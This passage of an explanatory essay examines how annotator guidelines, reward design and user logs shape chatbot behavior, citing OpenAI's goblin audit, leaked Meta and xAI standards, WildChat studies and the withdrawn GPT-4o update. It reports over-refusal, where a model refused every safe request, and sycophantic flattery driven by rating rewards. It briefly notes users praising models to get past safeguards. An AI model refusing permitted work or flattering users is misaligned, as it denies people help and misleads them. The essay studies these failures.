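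When a pair included "nuanced", participants chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. The lower rate may be another case of people recognizing a word as typical of AI.

The researchers caution that they can't tell whether the preference comes from who the participants were or from the task. People skimming an unfamiliar abstract may treat a sophisticated word as a sign of quality wherever they grew up. Annotators also tend to be young, and younger people may like words that were already becoming fashionable. Because the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, it can't separate dialect from these other causes. It also didn't test "delve", which the researchers had removed.

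### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The word habit that has been traced most thoroughly has no apparent connection with dialect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in a personality called Nerdy, which users could select for a playful, enthusiastic style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference.

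The company then examined answers written during reinforcement learning, comparing the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with the creature words. If the answers had come from different tasks, the creature words might have been linked to higher scores only because they appeared more often in easy or playful tasks.

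Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. As creature words became more common in answers with those instructions, they also became more common in answers without them, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Developers can spread the habit further by reusing a model's answers as training data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found the habit with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

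OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI has not published an experiment that retrains the model without the reward or without the reused answers, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

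This account shows that rewarding a style can give a model a habit of using particular words, and that the habit can continue after the reward ends. It doesn't support the idea that "delve" came from annotators' dialect. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's judgments, an AI judge or something else, and it doesn't mention annotators' backgrounds.

### Other explanations for "delve"

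Models could also have learned regional English during pretraining. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a version of the Nigerian-English explanation in which models pick up regional words from the internet rather than from annotators. The word counts make it unlikely that ChatGPT merely reproduced the average frequency of "delves" in its pretraining text, though OpenAI has not released that text. The base Llama's low use of "underscore" also suggests that pretraining frequencies alone don't explain such habits.

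Chatbots' style could still come from pretraining. A base model can imitate a school essay, a legal opinion or a forum post, and post-training may make the more formal writing more likely. This fits marcusolang's explanation, and it would require annotators to favor a formal tone, but not "delve" in particular.

AI judges could reinforce a habit even if no annotator shares it, especially if they favor text that resembles their own. This explanation is more plausible for recent models than for the first ChatGPT, since OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on people's rankings. Training on earlier models' answers, a form of distillation, can explain why several companies' models overuse the same words, but not where the first model got them.

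Annotators' dialect alone can't easily explain the differences between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. "Delves" became much less common, while "underscores" became 17 times as common. If dialect were the main cause, the workforce or its preferences would have had to change considerably between the two models. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that annotators may have reacted against "delve", but they warn that their method could have caused some of the difference.

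Researchers could narrow the possibilities by counting words in a model's output after each stage of training. Olmo's developers release the versions needed for this, saved after pretraining, SFT and preference training. An increase in a word after SFT would point to the demonstrations, and an increase after preference training would point to the judgments. For the original "delve", OpenAI could repeat its goblin audit on ChatGPT's early reward models and check whether they gave higher scores to answers with the word.

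To test the effect of dialect directly, researchers would need annotators in Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States to judge the same pairs under the same instructions and time limits. They could also vary the time limit to see whether people who skim rely more on impressive words. If two groups' preferences differed by only 2.4 points, detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,800 independent ratings from each group. Researchers could then train the same base model separately on each group's labels and count the words each resulting model uses.

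## How do the instructions given to annotators become model behavior?

Two annotators with the same background and tastes can still choose different answers if developers give them different instructions. These instructions, often called labeling guidelines, define a good answer and explain what to do when two goals conflict. Developers rarely publish them in full, so most users see only the resulting behavior.

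### From a guideline to a habit

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to refuse requests for criminal advice briefly and without scolding. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, give a simplified version of OpenAI's guideline for such cases. Annotators give 7 out of 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help. They take off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give 1 to any answer with forbidden content. Four answers to one request might then receive these ratings:

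| Answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 7 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 6 |
| Refusal that scolds and rambles | 5 |
| The criminal advice | 1 |

The four ratings give the reward model six pairs to learn from. Each pair records which answer won, but not which rule decided it or how large the gap was. If the reward model initially scores all four answers equally, the short refusal's win over the scolding one affects training as much as the rambling refusal's win over the criminal advice. The reward model has to infer from many such pairs whether annotators objected to the scolding, the length or something else, so it learns only an approximation of the guideline, which the assistant's users can't read. RLHF then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers, even to requests the guideline's writers never considered.

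### Three approaches from 2022

In 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each published their instructions to annotators. The models in those papers are several generations old, but the companies were unusually open about what they asked people to do.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed instructions, revised them during the project and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues published, a helpful answer follows the user's intention. For example, it answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, except when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task had low stakes. In borderline cases, annotators were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer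 assistant.

OpenAI told annotators to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in its final evaluations. When they labeled the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues say that they "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them raised difficult design questions. For example, the right amount of refusal depends on the application, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests.

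The finished model usually did what users asked, even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is consistent with labels that put helpfulness first, but the researchers didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed. A model that is better at following instructions may also follow harmful ones more readily, whatever its annotators' priorities were.

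Anthropic gave its annotators much more freedom. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In one of two tasks, workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful answer.

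The question the workers answered strongly affected what the reward models learned. Reward models trained mainly on data from one task did much worse than chance on the other, while those trained on data from both could handle both. The instruction to choose the more harmful answer also made conversations get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues say this let them explore bad behavior thoroughly, but was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior and caused subtle problems in RLHF.

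Later that year, Anthropic changed its approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but a model judged harmlessness using written principles. The paper explains that the earlier assistant had become evasive because crowd workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind divided its goals for the chatbot Sparrow into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". An annotator saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several replies. One reward model learned to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule, and others learned to predict which replies annotators would prefer. DeepMind used both kinds of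 reward model to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning. When annotators tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

With separate rules, a developer can find out which one a model breaks most often and collect more data on it. Specific questions also helped OpenAI's annotators, who at first had to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful. This required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class.

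Specific rules cover only the cases their writers think of, and Glaese and colleagues describe their list as incomplete. Their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because some requirements were ambiguous. One rule barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings, opinions or religious beliefs. A user who asked for its opinion might mistake the effect of that rule for a fact about the model.

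### When instructions leave something out

Mu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a gap in instructions can change a model. Their annotators, who had been labeling similar prompts for months under detailed guidelines, produced four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. After the first round of RLHF with this data, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set.

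OpenAI asked for varied answers to each prompt but did not specify how many safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as marked as bad. The reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

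A simplified calculation shows how such an imbalance can make a model refuse most safe requests. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, and refusals win three comparisons for every one they lose in its training data. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score of any refusal. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, RLHF multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{1.10/0.1}$, or about 59,000. A model that refused one safe request in a thousand would then refuse about 98% of them. OpenAI's reward model distinguished between the two kinds of request to some extent, since it didn't score refusals of safe requests above helpful answers.

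To fix the problem, the researchers replaced one imperfect answer to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused everything. Because the researchers changed the data and then saw the behavior change, the result is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between a guideline and a model's behavior.

In another OpenAI experiment, annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The gap in the instructions affected the labels, but the example doesn't show that a trained model gave the number to users abroad.

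An instruction can also have an unwanted effect. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible, but they did not test this. Annotators in other projects often preferred confident answers, so if the researchers are right, the instruction may have outweighed a common preference.

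### Copying the examples

Guidelines usually include examples, and annotators may copy these more closely than the developer intends. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language understanding. On average, the most common wording among the examples in a dataset's instructions appeared in 73% of those examples and about 60% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples used a particular phrasing to ask for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

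Some tasks may naturally lead to one kind of question, so the researchers also asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions.

| Task | Common wording | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| Whom or what a passage refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

Without examples, the students also used more kinds of wording: 10 instead of 4 on the first task, and 9 instead of 5 on the second. Ten students are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is large and in the same direction on both tasks.

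Parmar and colleagues then fine-tuned models only on questions with the common wording. Six of the datasets allow a comparison between two sizes of T5, an older Google model. The smaller model averaged 52.6 on test questions with the common wording and 44.0 on the rest, while the larger model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed both gaps, though it also gave the models more data. These models were not chat assistants, and stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. But an annotator writing demonstrations for an assistant could likewise copy the layout or tone of a sample answer, and SFT would teach the model to reproduce it.

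### Putting the rules directly into the reward

OpenAI's difficulty with refusals arose when it turned written rules into comparisons. Mu and colleagues therefore tried to skip that step. They broke the guidelines into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had an AI judge estimate the probability that each was true. The reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

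$$R(p,c) = R_{\text{RM}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is one of the judge's estimates or a combination of them, and $w_i$ is its weight. If refusing a safe request has a weight of −3 and the judge is 95% sure that an answer does this, the answer loses 2.85 points. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank artificial examples in the order the guidelines required. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the judge's prompts.

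After correcting the shortage of bad refusals, the researchers compared this method with training on human safety labels. People who knew the policy well judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data or method | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
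| With rules and an AI judge | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score weights avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals equally. On it, even the model with no safety training beat the one trained on human safety labels. A developer more concerned about unsafe answers might still prefer the model trained on human labels, which produced none in this test. The two safety methods also used different demonstrations for SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting rules directly into the reward.

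Rules are easier to update than labels, because a developer who changes a guideline may have to discard or replace old labels. Mu and colleagues trained a model with outdated safety labels, and it refused too many requests. Adding rules to the reward made the model safer and reduced needless refusals by 10%.

An AI judge still needs clear instructions and the ability to apply them. The largest judge the researchers tested judged 94% of individual statements correctly, compared with 44% for the smallest. A judge also can't make up for a rule its developer forgot. If the guideline rewards any hotline number, an AI judge may reward the US number more consistently than people did.

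### Leaked guidelines at Meta and xAI

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to make false statements as long as they acknowledged that the statements were untrue. The behavior they allowed was not necessarily what Meta considered ideal.

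Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing manufactured. The reported behavior resembles what the standards allowed, but neither report traces it to particular labels or training runs. The chatbots' prompts, their assigned characters or weak filters could also have caused it.

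According to documents that Business Insider reported on in February 2025, xAI instructed its annotators, whom it calls tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok. Some workers thought the training favored right-wing views. xAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

These documents show what xAI wanted its annotators to notice, but not how much their work changed Grok. The company also steers Grok with a system prompt, instructions the model receives before each conversation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to that prompt. To separate the effect of the annotators' work from that of the prompt, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the annotators' labels under the same system prompt.

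### Whose judgment should annotators give?

A guideline also has to make clear whose judgment the developer wants. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, as in InstructGPT. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning that a representative group decides how the model should behave and the designers accept its decision even if they disagree. Each role requires asking annotators a different kind of question.

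| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information about the range of views |
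| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the assistant be allowed to say this? | As a conflict to settle fairly |

The hotline example shows how the choice affects a guideline. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, OpenAI has to decide and write down what the model should do when it doesn't know the user's country. If they provide evidence, OpenAI should ask people who know about crisis services which answer would help. Authority is a poor fit because a US number wouldn't be useful elsewhere even if annotators voted for it. Coyne reserves authority mainly for questions such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy, and thinks companies can reasonably follow their own preferences on style.

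Labels can be inconsistent when annotators don't know whose standards to apply. Coyne criticizes OpenAI for asking annotators to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Annotators might then judge by different standards, which could partly explain low agreement. The criticism seems less serious for InstructGPT than for projects with less detailed instructions, since OpenAI defined each term at length and its researchers were available to answer questions.

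It isn't always clear which role a project has given its annotators. Coyne classifies Sparrow's annotators as sources of evidence, because they detect whether the model has broken a rule. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, so the annotators also extended the researchers' decisions to new conversations. The difference matters when an annotator and a researcher disagree about a case. The researcher can overrule a label that was meant to extend their own judgment, but if the label is evidence, they should consider whether the annotator noticed something important.

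Coyne also warns that companies may present annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while controlling their judgments. The annotators, rather than the company, could then seem responsible for a harmful answer. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities, such as accuracy and offensiveness. This is an argument about how projects should work, and Coyne notes that researchers still need to measure how instructions affect annotators' judgments.

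### Can public documents replace private guidelines?

Some developers now publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and annotators. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written mainly for the model itself. Claude uses it to produce training data and rank possible answers.

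These documents let users check whether a refusal or an unwelcome opinion fits the developer's stated intentions, and they let outsiders criticize those intentions. But a statement of desired behavior contains only part of what annotators or AI judges need. OpenAI's 2024 experiment produced a model that refused all safe requests, even though the company's policy already required the model to answer them. The missing instruction was how many bad refusals to include in the data, a detail that a public description of good behavior would probably omit.

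General principles also leave a lot of interpretation to whoever applies them. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer gives an AI judge too much discretion over what counts as harmful. Even under their own detailed policy, human labels agreed with automatic ones on only 85% of the prompts that the automatic system had classified as safe to answer.

When an AI judge replaces annotators, designers still extend their judgment by choosing the principles, according to Coyne, but the AI's interpretation of them depends on what it learned in pretraining. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. This gives the public some authority over them, though a model still determines how they apply to each answer.

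To trace a behavior back to its instructions, outsiders would need the working guidelines, including their examples, rating scales, revision dates and requirements for the mix of data. Working guidelines can contradict a company's official policy. Meta said that passages in its standards for conversations with children did so, and it removed them only after Reuters had obtained the document.

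## Are real users' conversations better training data than prompts written by contractors?

Unlike annotators working under contract, people who ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter don't follow a developer's guidelines. Logs of such conversations contain three possible kinds of training data: the users' prompts, the model's answers, and signs of whether users were satisfied, such as a thumbs-up, an edit or a complaint. A developer can use one of these without the others, for example by keeping the prompts and having a stronger model write new answers. Users may write useful prompts without being good judges of the answers.

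### Customers' and annotators' prompts in InstructGPT

OpenAI first asked annotators to write prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. Ouyang and colleagues asked for three kinds of prompt: any task the annotator could think of, an instruction with several worked examples, and a task based on a use that customers had described when they applied for access. Later prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with models. The table gives lengths in tokens for the demonstrations used in SFT.

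| Who wrote the prompt | Average prompt | Median prompt | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 437 | 324 | 38 | 18 |
| Customers | 153 | 67 | 88 | 39 |

Customers wrote shorter prompts than the annotators did, but their prompts needed longer answers. Much of the length of the annotators' prompts probably comes from the worked examples. OpenAI also made several training prompts from a single annotator's instruction by choosing different examples each time, so the 11,295 annotator prompts in the SFT data cover fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks.

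Customers also made sensitive requests, which annotators seem to have rarely invented. In the reward model's training data, where customers wrote 80% of the prompts, 6.9% of prompts involved sensitive content, compared with 0.9% in the SFT data, where customers wrote 11%. However, OpenAI changed its labels for prompts during the project, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

The comparison with FLAN and T0 suggests that academic task collections were further from what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues note that the mix of tasks was different and that it is hard to build academic datasets with inputs as varied as real users' requests. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of customers' prompts from that of annotators' prompts. The customers also weren't typical of the public, since for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with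 its own employees.

### Two public collections of conversations

Companies usually keep their users' conversations private, so most public research relies on two collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Users reached the chatbots through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and didn't need an account but had to accept two consent notices. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the site that ran Chatbot Arena, where visitors could compare models or talk to a single one.

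| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models, with Vicuna 13B in about half the conversations |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Average user message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Average answer | 441 tokens | 216 tokens |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| User messages that OpenAI's filter marked as toxic | 6.1% | 3.1% |

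The last figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of 1,000 examples. For comparison, the filter flagged 0.5% of user messages in the volunteers' Open Assistant data and almost none in Dolly.

The users of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat don't represent the public. Zheng and colleagues say most LMSYS-Chat-1M users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, with many adversarial and explicit prompts near the start. Zhao and colleagues think that many WildChat users worked in IT, that links on Reddit brought in others, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. The two groups also differed in what they asked for. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% of opening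 prompts asked for help with writing and 7% for code, while coding and software were the largest group of topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Some of the text is barely conversation. *WildVis* (2024) identifies a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people generated prompts for Midjourney, an image-making program. Zheng and colleagues found many prompts that shared a template and may have been submitted by scripts. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because the number of daily conversations has huge, irregular spikes.

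Many real prompts are also very easy. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo score Arena prompts by how well they would test a model's abilities. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 52% of the time on 50 of the highest-scoring prompts, compared with 22% on 50 of the lowest-scoring prompts. If two models answer an easy prompt about equally well, a user's choice between them adds little information.

### Fine-tuning on the logs

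Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on WildChat conversations from before mid-July 2023 to make WildLlama. They used the same settings as Vicuna, an open assistant trained on conversations from ShareGPT. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, WildLlama scored 6.35, Vicuna 6.13 and GPT-3.5 7.94. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the 0.22 gap is weak evidence that WildLlama is better than Vicuna. In direct comparisons with Vicuna, WildLlama won 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. Llama 2 Chat, which unlike the other two had gone through RLHF, beat both in direct comparisons.

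Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on two selections from their logs. One had 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other had 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes.

| Training data for Llama 2 7B | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
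| Open models' answers that users voted for | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna) | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |

Training on the conversations with commercial models gave nearly the same MT-Bench score as training on ShareGPT, with about a tenth of the tokens. The model trained on answers that users had voted for did worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the weaker answers of open models. Users could only vote for the best answer they were shown, and in 2023 the best answer from an open model was often poor. But this dataset also had fewer tokens and different prompts. Some test questions may also have appeared in the conversation logs, because users like to try benchmark questions on new models.

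These experiments provide little evidence on whether users write better prompts than annotators. WildLlama, Vicuna and the better of Zheng and colleagues' two models were all trained mainly on commercial models' answers, so they are cases of distillation. In a fair test, researchers would have one model answer equal numbers of users' and annotators' prompts, then train a model on each set. Another useful test is to remove the user conversations from a full training mixture, as Tülu 3's developers did with WildChat.

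Zhao and colleagues measured the range of the prompts by training Llama 2 7B on each of several datasets and calculating the probability each resulting model assigned to the opening prompts in the others. Excluding the models trained on those same datasets, the WildChat model had the lowest loss (it assigned the highest probability) on prompts from Open Assistant and ShareGPT, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers didn't make the datasets equal in size, which gave the larger ones an advantage.

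### Learning from users' replies

Few users rate answers, but many reply in ways that reveal a problem. A user who asks for a plot and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?" probably didn't get what they wanted. Researchers call such replies implicit feedback.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, and 40% made a new request. 26.5% retried a request with feedback, 4.8% repeated one without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages retried a request with feedback. These figures define feedback broadly, to include any message that refines the original request.

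Automatic classification of feedback is also unreliable. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user reply in about 100 conversations by hand. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the replies they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the replies it labeled as feedback were something else. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.70), so most of those errors probably came from the model and not from an unclear definition.

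Users' praise was a poor guide to good model behavior. In both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request it could have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safeguards and praised the model to encourage it. Complaints seem more informative, because they usually followed an unsatisfactory answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

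Liu and colleagues then tested whether users' complaints improve training. In each condition, GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to 20,000 user requests, using either the request alone or the request and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B on these answers. They also tried KTO, a method that trains on single answers marked as good or bad, using the original answers and the users' reactions. The table shows the results for WildChat data, with GPT-4 as judge. WildBench contains harder requests from the same source as WildChat.

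| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with praise and complaints (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers guided by the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

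Using the complaints improved scores on MT-Bench's short questions but lowered them on WildBench. Most of the improvement on WildBench came from GPT-4o mini's better answers, whether or not a user had complained. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that complaints teach a model to infer wishes the user hasn't stated. In the plot example, the model would learn to label the axis without being asked. That may please a user who forgets to ask, but a model that adds things no one requested can do worse when the instructions are precise.

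A separate check supports this explanation. A reward model given only the original request from LMSYS-Chat-1M scored the complaint-guided answer higher than the fresh one 19% of the time. Adding the complaint raised this to 48%, so the guided answers still had no advantage.

Jin and colleagues got better results with preference training. They replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, then had Llama revise them based on the user's next message. They used DPO to train Llama to prefer the revision to the original. In a second method, a reward model used a summary of the user's past preferences to choose among 64 answers. The first column of results shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's on new WildChat messages.

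| Training method | New WildChat messages | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's reply | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model alone | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with a summary of the user | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The users' replies added 5.7 points on WildChat messages but about one point or less on the two standard tests. A reward model that had no information about the user did far better on those tests than rewrites did. Ten people who compared the answers preferred both new methods to the original Llama in over 70% of cases, but they didn't compare the new methods with the versions that didn't use users' replies.

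Users' replies helped little without filtering. When Jin and colleagues kept every rewrite, the score on WildChat messages rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 when a reward model removed the poor ones. Logs contain harmful requests, contradictory complaints and feedback that makes an answer worse, so much of the benefit depended on the reward model's ability to recognize good answers without the user's help.

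Coding assistants have a clearer signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trained its autocomplete model on these choices. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $a$, its expected reward is

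$$0.75a - 0.25(1-a) = a - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But programmers may accept code that contains a bug they haven't noticed, and the accept button records only their first impression.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

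On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

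OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

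A simple calculation shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 above the honest one. If the ratings have weight $w$, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

$$g = 0.5w - 0.3.$$

As in the earlier sycophancy example, RLHF with a KL penalty of 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{g/0.1}$. If a model flattered users 20% of the time before this training, it would do so 1% of the time afterward with $w = 0$, 13% with $w = 0.5$ and 65% with $w = 1$. At a weight of 0.5, the total reward still favors honesty, but the model flatters users much more often than it would without the ratings.

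OpenAI's account doesn't include a version trained without the ratings, so it's uncertain how much they contributed. Annotators can also reward agreement, which may already have made the earlier GPT-4o somewhat sycophantic.

OpenAI's tests missed the change. The automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' results were positive.

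Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give detailed feedback. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction, which is much harder to measure than clicks.

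### Users who are easy to manipulate

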